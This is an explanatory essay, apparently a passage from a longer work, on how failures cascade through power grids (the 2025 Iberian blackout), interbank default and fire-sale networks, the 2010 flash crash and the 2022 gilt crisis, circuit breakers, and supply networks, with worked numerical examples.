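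The companies involved disagree about which of these causes mattered most. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) emphasizes power plants that tripped incorrectly or did not absorb enough reactive power. Rouco, whose study Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned, emphasizes Red Eléctrica's decision to run so few conventional plants in the south and centre. Each account favours the companies that paid for it. The panel did not assign blame, but its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, a finding compatible with both accounts.

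### Why load shedding did not help

When a grid loses generation, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls below 50 cycles per second, which triggers automatic load shedding (disconnecting some customers). The Spanish and Portuguese schemes worked as designed on 28 April, but they were designed to correct a shortage of power, not the overvoltage that had caused this one. Shedding load does not lower the voltage and can raise it, because lines that serve fewer customers carry less power. EPRI suspects that load shedding made the overvoltage worse.

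The panel's simulations indicate that the two countries would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating machines to resist changes in speed. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia for the blackout.

### A grid that passed the test

Digital Substation reports that all of the grid operators' coordination calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure that morning. The regional centres that check plans across borders had also found no violations, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), which summarizes the factual report. But these were planning calculations, so they do not show whether the grid was still secure at 12:32. Operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace a check that runs every few minutes. It found no public record of which tools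 the Spanish control room had.

Red Eléctrica argues that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is right in a narrow sense, because the rule covers the loss of one plant and many failed. But each failure raised the voltage for the remaining plants, so the failures were not independent. The amount of lost generation was also not exceptional. The three large trips removed about 2,000 MW, and Rouco points out that Spanish procedures require the grid to survive the loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit.

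More importantly, Red Eléctrica's daily calculations assumed that every generator obeyed the voltage rules. As in the example of the four solar plants, such calculations cannot reveal a relay with the wrong threshold or a plant that absorbs too little reactive power. The N-1 check also assesses the grid after it has settled, and on 28 April the grid never settled. Local network companies could not see the output of small solar systems in real time. The official incident scale counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, but the Spanish grid was more than 10% above its nominal voltage for only 16 seconds, according to the section of the final report that *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces.

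The routine test would have given operators a useful warning, with time to act, before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its 2004 final report that the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at 14:14 without the operators noticing. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees, although none was loaded beyond its rating. Just before the first line failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. Afterward it no longer met the N-1 rule, but FirstEnergy did not run the analysis that would have shown this. The cascade became fast and uncontrollable only after 16:05, and the task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented this. In Spain, by contrast,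 planners ran the test and found no problem, and the grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the first large trip.

### What a better search could have found

Red Eléctrica's records already contained some of the evidence. On 22 and 24 April, voltages in parts of Spain had moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes. Rouco shows that these swings are hard to see in a plot of the voltage but obvious in a measure of how fast it changes, both on those days and on the morning of the 28th. Overvoltage had also disconnected generators and customers several times in recent years. Investigating those trips could have revealed bad relay settings, and the panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected trip.

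A search could also have estimated how close the grid was to collapse. Rouco and two colleagues reconstructed the state of the grid at 12:30 and simulated the gradual loss of renewable generation in the south-west until the voltage went out of control. At one substation, the margin was 1,268 MW, less than the generation lost in the three large trips. With the power plants that ran two days later, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia, the margin would have been 2,758 MW. If operators had not switched lines and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30, it would have been 2,964 MW. This is the best evidence that someone could have found the weakness in advance. But the team did the calculation after the blackout, when they knew what to look for, and the companies that commissioned it own conventional power plants.

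Before April 2025, nobody had linked a cascade of rising voltages to a blackout in continental Europe, which is why few people would have thought to look for such a cascade. Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes that blackout to running the grid above its limit of 420 kV, which operators could have seen by comparing the voltage with the limit. The Spanish grid needed a more elaborate test, and *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes one that simulates how voltages change from moment to moment and includes the settings of protective relays.

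Such a test needs data that no single organization had. Red Eléctrica had the grid model and the voltage records, while the relay settings were spread across many power plants and substations, some owned by third parties. The clearest evidence about rooftop solar came from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report* says that even after the blackout, the panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, and some was still missing when it published its factual report. An outsider would have had less data. Rouco's team used data available to Endesa and Iberdrola as participants in the electricity system, and he states that public information would not have been enough.

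Even with all this data, nobody could have predicted the date of the collapse, which followed two oscillations, the operators' response to them and a sudden drop in renewable output, all within half an hour. But a search could have shown that the grid had too little margin to survive such a combination, which would have been reason enough to run more conventional plants in the south.

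## How defaults and forced selling spread through finance

Financial failures spread through defaults and forced selling, which often happen together. A bank that cannot repay what it borrowed leaves its lenders short of money, and some of them may then default too. An investor that has to sell an asset quickly pushes down its price, which can force other owners to sell as well. A map of who owes money to whom shows only how defaults could spread.

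### Chains of default

Banks and other financial firms borrow heavily from each other. *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) cites an estimate that other financial institutions account for 23% of the assets of bank holding companies and 48% of their liabilities. How much a bank can repay therefore depends on how much others repay it, which may in turn depend on how much it repays them. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) gives a method for calculating all these payments at once.

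In their model, a bank pays its debts in full if it has enough money. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, and its creditors divide the money in proportion to what it owes them. The total payment p_i of bank i is therefore

p_i = min(D_i, c_i + Σ_j a_ji p_j)

Here D_i is what bank i owes other banks, c_i is the value of its assets outside the banking system, p_j is the total bank j pays, and a_ji is the share of that payment that goes to bank i. A clearing vector is a set of payments that satisfies the equation for every bank at once. Eisenberg and Noe proved that one always exists.

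Suppose bank A owes 50 to B and 50 to C, B owes 60 to C, and C owes 40 to A. A also has assets of 65 outside the banking system, B has 15 and C has none. If everyone pays, A has 65 + 40 = 105 to cover debts of 100, and B has 15 + 50 = 65 to cover 60, so each has 5 to spare. C receives 110 and owes 40, so it has 70 to spare.

Then A's outside assets lose 25 and are worth 40. To find the clearing vector, we first assume that every bank pays in full, then check which ones cannot. A has its own 40 plus 40 from C, or 80, so it defaults and pays 40 each to B and C. B has 15 plus the 40 from A, or 55, so it defaults too, although it made no bad investment, and pays 55 to C. C receives 95 and can still pay its 40 to A, so the calculation is complete. Each round either adds a default or ends the process, so there are never more rounds of default than banks, and a computer can clear even a large network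 quickly.

The owners of A and B have lost 5 each and C has lost 15, so defaults in this model spread the original loss of 25 without adding to it. Real defaults also destroy value through legal fees, broken contracts and hurried sales, and Jackson and Pernoud cite estimates that creditors recover only 56% to 57% in a bankruptcy. If each default in the example costs 10, A pays only 35 to each creditor, B pays 40, and C receives 75 instead of 110, which raises the total loss to 45.

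With default costs, banks can also fail only because they expect each other to. Suppose two banks owe each other 100 and each has outside assets of 10. If both pay, each has 110 and both are sound. Without default costs, this is the only possible outcome, because a bank that has received nothing can still pay 10, which lets the other pay 20, and so on until both have paid in full. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, proves that the basic model always has exactly one clearing vector, under the convention that payments are zero if no bank has any outside assets. But if a default costs 20, a bank that receives nothing loses its 10 to those costs and pays nothing, so the other bank fails in the same way.

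With the same balance sheets, the two banks can then either both be sound or both fail. Jackson and Pernoud prove that this happens only if the debts contain a certain kind of cycle. Banks can remove the danger by cancelling debts that offset each other, a practice known as compression. If they don't, a rumour may be enough to bring them down. A search only for losses on outside assets would miss this weakness.

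### When more connections help and when they hurt

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that whether banks are safer with many connections or with few depends on the size of the shock. Economists had disagreed for years about which was safer.

In a simple example, ten banks owe each other large debts, and each has 4 to spare after paying its depositors. One of them then loses 30. In a complete network, where every bank has borrowed equally from all the others, the bank that suffers the loss absorbs 4 and defaults. The remaining 26 falls on its nine creditors, which lose about 2.9 each and survive. In a ring, where each bank has borrowed from only one other, the whole 26 falls on a single creditor. It absorbs 4, defaults and passes on 22, and the losses continue around the ring until seven banks have failed.

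If the first loss is 50 instead, each creditor in the complete network loses about 5.1, which is more than it can bear, and all ten banks fail. The critical size of the first loss is ε* = n(a − v), where n is the number of banks, a is what each normally earns and v is what each owes to depositors and others it must pay first. In the example this is 10 × 4 = 40, the total the banks can spare. The complete network is the safest arrangement for losses below this size, but is as bad as the ring for larger ones.

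If the banks were split into two groups of five, with no debts between the groups, a loss of 50 would damage only one group. But that group can absorb only 20, so its depositors would lose the other 30, compared with 10 in the complete network. A regulator might not consider the split an improvement, since it saves five banks partly at the expense of the other five banks' depositors.

Spreading debts more evenly can also cause more banks to fail when the shock is small. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a ring in which each bank deals with two neighbours. If each bank owes its neighbours equal amounts, a certain loss brings down three banks. If each owes slightly more to one neighbour than to the other, the same loss brings down only two, because the third bank was just short of the money it needed and now has enough. They also find that standard measures of how central a bank is may fail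 to identify the most dangerous one. Measures based on a power grid's wiring had a similar weakness.

*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models a financial system in which contagion is unlikely but can spread extremely widely when it happens. A bank that lends to many others can survive the failure of any one of them, so contagion rarely starts. But if several banks fail, the same links expose almost every bank to more than one of the failures. Shocks of the same size can therefore have very different effects depending on where they hit. Gai and Kapadia conclude that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to what would happen next. Carlson and Doyle's "robust yet fragile" forest had the same property, though there it resulted from a planner's design.

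Banks that owe each other nothing may still own the same assets. Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, add shared holdings to the clearing model and ask how large unpaid debts could become if prices move by at most a given amount. They divide each bank's spare resources by its sensitivity to prices, and the smallest result is the largest price move that cannot cause any default. Beyond that point, the worst-case loss at first grows at a steady or increasing rate as the price move gets larger. Once a price move could leave some bank unable to cover its debts outside the banking system, the worst-case loss may jump. Mild stress tests are therefore a poor basis for estimating the damage from severe shocks.

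Calculating the effect of a known shock is much easier than finding the worst one. Hemenway and Khanna (2018) prove in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* that, in a related model, it is NP-hard to find the largest number of failures that a limited fall in asset values can cause. This means that no known method is both exact and fast on every large case.

### Fire sales

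A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices, which forces more selling. It usually involves leverage, the ratio of an investor's assets to its equity (its assets minus its debts).

Suppose a fund has assets of 100, debts of 95 and equity of 5. Its leverage is 20, the most its lenders allow. The assets then lose 1% of their value, which leaves the fund with assets of 99, equity of 4 and leverage of almost 25. With equity of 4 it may hold assets of only 80, so it has to sell 19, almost a fifth of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt.

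Suppose also that selling 19 lowers the price by 0.5%, and that the fund receives the old price for what it sells. The remaining 80 loses 0.4, equity falls to 3.6, and the fund may hold only 72. Its holdings are worth 79.6, so it sells another 7.6. This lowers the price by a further 0.2%, and the third sale is only 2.7. The sales soon die out, but by then the fund has lost about a third of its equity.

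The outcome is much worse if four such funds own the same asset. In the first round they sell 76 between them, which lowers the price by 2%. Each fund's remaining 80 loses 1.6, its equity falls to 2.4, and the limit on its assets falls to 48. Each must now sell 30.4, more than in the first round. By the time the selling stops, an initial price fall of 1% has wiped out about 95% of the funds' equity. The four funds resemble a sandpile in which each rolling grain at first dislodges more than one other on average, whereas with one fund each grain dislodges less than one.

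A supervisor who examined the funds separately would conclude that each could survive a fall of 1%. To find the weakness, the supervisor would have to add up the funds' holdings and debts and estimate how far their sales would move the price. The effect on the price is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how many buyers are willing to trade when the funds sell.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

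A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-documented one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Staff from two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and the main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

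The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the value of shares it owned. The official report does not name the company, but Daly identifies it as Waddell & Reed in *The Telltale Trade*.

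The company used an automated program set to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable if heavy trading means many buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program's target is 900. If traders resell each contract once, volume doubles and the target rises to 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours, according to the official report.

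The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They then traded mostly with each other. The official report found that in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

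Meanwhile, the other buyers were disappearing. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, reports that traders' offers to buy, added up across all price levels, fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. But the number of offers very close to the current price had been steady for most of the day, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices fell. The exchange published offers only at the ten price levels nearest to the last trade, so traders could not see the whole decline, which investigators later found in the full records.

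At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is designed to do this when automatic sell orders are about to trigger one another and push the price too far. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the remaining 40,000 during the recovery. The size of the order alone therefore cannot explain the crash. The speed of the program's selling and the shortage of buyers at the time must also have mattered a great deal.

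The worst disruption in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying E-minis and selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Trading firms told Berman's colleagues that they had pulled back because they had reached their own risk limits or no longer trusted the prices on their screens. Shares of Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, although Berman calculates that $25 million would have bought everything sold in that second minute at the higher price. Some shares traded at a penny or less. Many of these trades were with stub quotes, absurdly low or high prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to always offer some price.

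After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. Trades closer to the 2:40 prices stood, so people who had sold Procter & Gamble at its lowest price did not get their shares back. The official report warned that unclear rules for cancelling trades could discourage buyers, who cannot know during a crash whether their purchases will stand.

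### The dispute over the cause

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers considered excessive reliance on computers and high-frequency trading a main cause of the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders were to blame, using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day but never held much.

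These accounts did not change their behaviour during the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or the earlier days, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Arbitrage traders and others who could hold larger positions bought most of these, but only at much lower prices. A slide presentation of the study, also called *The Flash Crash*, states flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

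That conclusion is fair about the start of the crash, but a strategy that is harmless on most days can still make a crash worse. When these traders sold their 2,000 contracts, offers to buy were already running out, and Kirilenko and colleagues confirm that prices fell considerably further at the same time. In the stock market, Berman found that high-frequency traders took as much from the supply of willing buyers and sellers as they added to it. In his view, they did not start the wave of selling, but they "did ride that wave down".

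The role of the large order is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, which found that half of the orders were of a kind that trades immediately at the best available price. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit".

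In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010. The CFTC alleged in a parallel civil case that at times that day his orders had made up a fifth or more of all offers to sell. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, a form of market manipulation. He also agreed to give up about $12.9 million of profits. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. The court did not have to decide whether he had caused the crash. The spoofing count cannot have concerned the crash, because Congress did not pass the law that specifically banned spoofing until two months after it.

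Sarao probably caused little of the crash. He had used the same methods on many other days without a crash, and by the CFTC's own account he switched off his main program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the afternoon from detailed order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017). They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the official explanation consistent with the data. He may have added to the pressure on a market already short of buyers, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

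None of the people involved seems to have been looking for a way to crash the market. The fund company wanted to protect its shares, and Sarao wanted to make money from small price movements. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation of an event that lasted just over half an hour. They spent about three of those months collecting comparable records from the different stock exchanges, according to Berman.

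### The British gilt crisis of 2022

Fire sales can also take days, and they can happen in markets that investors consider very safe. British pension funds owe payments decades into the future. When long-term interest rates fall, the funds need more money today to be sure of making those payments. Many protect themselves by owning British government bonds, known as gilts, whose prices rise when rates fall. To own enough gilts and still have money for other investments, they borrowed, often through specialized funds. This strategy is called liability-driven investment (LDI).

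Suppose an LDI fund has borrowed 200 and owns gilts worth 300, so its equity is 100 and its leverage is 3. A long-term gilt can lose about 20% of its value when its yield, the return that buyers demand, rises by one percentage point. After that loss, the gilts are worth 240, equity is 40 and leverage is 6. Unless the pension funds that own it provide more cash, the fund has to sell half of its gilts to bring its leverage back to 3.

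On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and yields on its bonds, known as gilts, rose sharply. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds asked the pension schemes that owned them for cash. Many small schemes shared pooled funds, and their trustees could not supply the cash fast enough, so the funds began to sell gilts, which pushed yields up further. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in a letter on 5 October that fund managers had warned they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts within a short time, in a market where about £12 billion changed hands on an average day.

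On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day. The yield on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion in total, stopped on 14 October as announced, and had sold everything at a profit by mid-January. Bank staff later estimated that forced selling had caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

Higher yields had improved the long-term finances of most pension schemes, because the value of their future payments fell by more than their assets did. But the schemes did not have enough cash when they needed it, a problem that a test of their ability to meet long-term obligations would have missed. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined pension funds' use of borrowed money in 2018, but yields in September 2022 rose faster and further than in any scenario the funds had prepared for. In March 2023 the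 committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points.

In 2022 officials had several days to understand the problem, telephone fund managers and design a response, but in May 2010 only a few minutes passed between the first signs of trouble and the worst of the crash, and the only effective response came from software.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading after a large price move. The halt gives people time to check whether the prices are real and buyers time to arrive. It can also interrupt feedback between trading programs. For example, a program set to sell 9% of recent trading volume sells nothing when that volume is zero.

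US exchanges introduced circuit breakers that stop trading across the whole market after the crash of October 1987. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010 because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9% at worst. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Some trading venues and firms had their own pauses, but these began at different times and worked in different ways. Berman compares the result to a stadium where half the spectators stand while the rest sit, so that many cannot see the field.

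Regulators first dealt with individual shares. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told a Senate committee two weeks after the crash that exchanges were preparing limits on how far a share could move before trading paused. Under the rule that followed, all US exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The rule covered S&P 500 shares at first, and later about a thousand companies and some funds. Berman reports that it paused trading in about a dozen shares in the first few months. The SEC also banned stub quotes far from the market price.

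In 2013 exchanges began to replace this rule with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The thresholds for halting the whole market also changed. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

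The pause in the E-mini is the most striking evidence for circuit breakers, since prices recovered afterwards even though the large seller still had more than half of its contracts to sell. But it is only one case, and buyers might have returned anyway. The market-wide rule was tested for longer in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it halted US share trading on four days. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no rush to sell as prices approached the threshold. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but the disorder of 2010 did not recur around the halts.

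Critics of circuit breakers worry that investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and so bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Jiang Wang and colleagues, presents a theoretical model in which a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as the threshold approaches. China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. It closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry, so the episode may be better evidence against that design than against circuit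 breakers in general.

Halting one part of a market can also cause trouble in another. On 24 August 2015 the new US system produced almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC. Exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares, fell far below the value of those shares, partly because traders could not tell what a basket was worth while some of its shares were not trading. On 7 October 2016 the British pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes in early Asian trading. An inquiry by a committee of central banks found that a pause in the futures market had probably made the fall worse, because some banks relied on futures prices to set their own and stopped trading when those prices disappeared.

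Many markets have no common circuit breaker. Dealers trade US government bonds and currencies on many separate platforms, and no single exchange can halt all of that trading. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and recovered within 12 minutes, without any obvious news. US authorities did not identify a single cause. Market-wide halts with widely spaced thresholds have a fairly good record in the US stock market, but that record is weak support for relying on circuit breakers elsewhere.

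Firms and exchanges can also stop a dangerous order before it reaches the market. The CFTC (2020) proposed that futures exchanges apply such checks to all electronic orders, and it adopted the principles in December 2020. But even good checks can let part of a bad order through. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a program that began to sell it across Europe. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales, but share prices in several countries had already dropped sharply, and the main Swedish index briefly fell about 8%.

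## How shortages spread through supply networks

If a tyre maker receives only 60% of the rubber it needs, it can make at most 60% of its usual number of tyres, however much steel wire it has. Its customers are short of tyres, and its wire supplier loses 40% of the tyre maker's usual orders. Shortages in a supply network therefore spread downstream, towards the final product, while lost orders spread upstream, towards the raw materials.

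Stocks delay both effects. Suppose a car factory uses 1,000 chips a day and keeps 20,000 in its warehouse. If deliveries stop, it runs normally for 20 days and then shuts down. If the chip maker also has ten days of finished chips to deliver, the factory shuts down 30 days after the fault. People therefore have more time to respond than in a power grid, but they can't see the shortage in the factory's output until the stocks run out.

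Most firms also know little about their suppliers' suppliers. A car maker that buys the same part from two companies, so that one can back up the other, may not know that both depend on one chip plant. Toyota, Nissan and Boeing had to halt production after the 2011 Japanese earthquake because they relied on suppliers concentrated in the affected region, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *Evidence and trends for supply chain vulnerability and resilience* (2026). *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) cites an estimate that firms the disaster had not directly damaged lost output worth 2.3% of GDP.

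### Why many layers of production create a jump

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model products that need several specially made inputs, each of which needs several inputs of its own. Every product needs m inputs, and a firm has n possible suppliers for each. A link between two firms works with probability x. It may fail because a shipment is late, for example, or because the part does not fit. The reliability r is the share of firms that can produce, and in a network with many layers it solves

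r = [1 − (1 − xr)^n]^m

A supplier is useful to a firm only if it can produce and the link between them works, which happens with probability xr. The probability that all n suppliers of an input fail is (1 − xr)^n, so the firm obtains that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs all m inputs, so it can produce with probability (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

Suppose each product needs two inputs and each input has two possible suppliers. The firms in the first layer buy from suppliers that never fail, because those suppliers use only goods that anyone can buy off the shelf. Applying the formula one layer at a time gives the share of firms that can produce:

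| Layer | Links work 85% of the time | Links work 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 87% | 42% |
| 14 | 87% | 1% |

In the first layer, the share of firms able to produce is only four percentage points lower with the weaker links than with the slightly stronger ones. By the fourteenth layer, almost no firms can produce with the weaker links, while 87% still can with the stronger ones. The threshold is x = 27/32, or about 84%. At that value reliability settles at about 79%, and at any lower value it eventually falls to zero.

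The jump occurs because backup suppliers can absorb only small problems. When links are close to the critical strength and more than 79% of suppliers can produce, a further one-point fall in that share reduces the share of working customers by less than one point, so the damage shrinks from layer to layer. Below 79%, the same fall reduces it by more than one point, and the damage grows with each layer, because both suppliers of an input fail together more often and each firm needs both of its inputs. If each product needs only one such input, reliability declines gradually, though it still reaches zero at x = 50%. If firms can buy from any working supplier, the number of layers makes no difference.

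The exact jump requires an unlimited number of layers. When links work 84% of the time, just below the critical value, 83% of firms in the tenth layer can still produce. In a real network with ten layers, production would therefore fall steeply rather than all at once. That is still dangerous, since the tenth layer's output would halve if links worked 80% of the time instead of 85%.

Firms can pay to strengthen their links, but part of the benefit goes to their customers and their customers' customers. Elliott and colleagues show that, across a range of costs and profits, firms invest just enough to keep the network at the point where slightly weaker links would make output collapse. A planner who cared about total output would never choose that level of investment. A sandpile also keeps returning to its critical slope, but in supply networks the cause is firms' incentives.

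In this model, the network fails when all its links weaken slightly at once, perhaps because credit becomes harder to get or courts take longer to enforce contracts. The model assumes a very large number of small firms, so no particular firm is the weak point, and someone who searched only for a critical factory would miss the weakness.

There is good evidence that shortages spread when production needs several inputs. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants led 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to shut down, which reduced the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. Elliott and colleagues also cite a study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that when a natural disaster hits a supplier, its customers' other suppliers suffer too, although they should have gained business if they sold substitutes. But neither example shows a whole network so fragile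 that a small shock would make production collapse, which remains a theoretical result.

### The firms whose failure would matter most

Real economies also have single firms whose failure could do great damage. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) looked for them in Hungarian tax records. Hungary charges value added tax on sales between firms, so the records show who sells to whom and for how much. The researchers used anonymized data from the central bank and kept every link with at least two transactions, giving a network of 91,595 firms for 2017.

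They then simulated the failure of each firm in turn. Their economic systemic risk index (ESRI) measures the share of the network's total output that would be lost if firm i failed and nobody replaced its supplies or its orders:

ESRI_i = Σ_j (s_j / S)(1 − h_j)

Here s_j is firm j's normal sales, S is the total sales of all firms, and h_j is the share of its normal output that firm j can still produce once the shock has spread. Suppose three firms have sales of 10, 30 and 60. If the first fails, the second loses half its output and the third loses nothing, the total loss is 10 + 15 = 25 out of 100, so the first firm's index is 25%.

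The simulation distinguishes essential inputs from those a firm can do without for a while. A tyre maker needs rubber to produce anything, but it can postpone hiring a consultant. In the main version, manufacturers and other producers of physical goods treat one another's goods as essential and services as non-essential.

For 32 firms, about 0.035% of the total, the index was around 23%. Only 165 firms had an index above 1%, and the median firm's was less than 0.0002%. The 32 values are nearly equal because about two thirds of these firms supply each other with essential inputs, so if one fails, the others fail too. The rest supply this core. Some are small, and their failure matters only because a core firm depends on them.

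Among most firms, larger ones tend to have a higher index. But among the 32, sales and purchases differed by a factor of up to about 10,000, so a regulator who monitored only the largest companies would miss several of the most dangerous. Reducing the risk could be fairly cheap in these cases, because a core firm that finds a second source for the part no longer depends on the small supplier.

The list goes out of date quickly. Of the 32 firms at the top in 2016, only 20 were still there in 2017. Diem and colleagues could not determine how much of this turnover was due to new suppliers, lost contracts or changes in market share.

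The 23% figure depends heavily on which inputs the researchers treated as essential. When they treated every input as essential, the top group grew to 66 firms with an index of about 42%, and there was no such group when they treated none as essential. The data also exclude imports, a serious gap for a small, open economy, and the simulation assumes that firms with a small market share are easy to replace. The finding that risk is concentrated in a few firms is therefore more convincing than the exact percentage.

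The UK government has since applied the same index to firm-to-firm data for a sample of goods. The Government Office for Science's *Global Supply Chains* (2026) also found that a small number of firms and countries account for most of the risk. Some high-risk firms were in low-risk countries, so a search by country would miss them.

Calculating the index has also become much faster. Devetak and Klimek's software takes seven minutes to do it for an artificial economy of 100,000 firms, compared with more than 16 hours for the older program. But that calculation covers only the failure of one firm at a time. The economy has about five billion pairs of firms, and testing them all at the same speed would take about eight months.

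### Rebuilding the missing map

Few countries have records as complete as Hungary's, and those that do rarely share them. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) cites an estimate of 13 billion supply links among more than 300 million firms worldwide. Researchers have tried to fill the gaps with statistics and machine learning.

*Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2025) estimates supply links between firms using only public statistics on firm sizes and trade between industries. Its statistical algorithm, which uses no machine learning, is more likely to link two firms if they are large and their industries trade heavily with each other. It then sets the value of each link so that the totals stay close to the published figures. The algorithm produced a US network of 6.5 million firms and 340 million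 links in about four hours on one workstation. The paper also reconstructs networks for Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Finland and Denmark.

The researchers checked the Japanese version against a real map of Japan's supply network. It correctly reproduced a few firms with an enormous number of customers, although the algorithm had not used any real links. This is good evidence about the network's general shape. But the reconstruction's firms are statistical approximations that don't correspond to particular real companies, so a search could show how common dangerous positions are, but not which companies occupy them.

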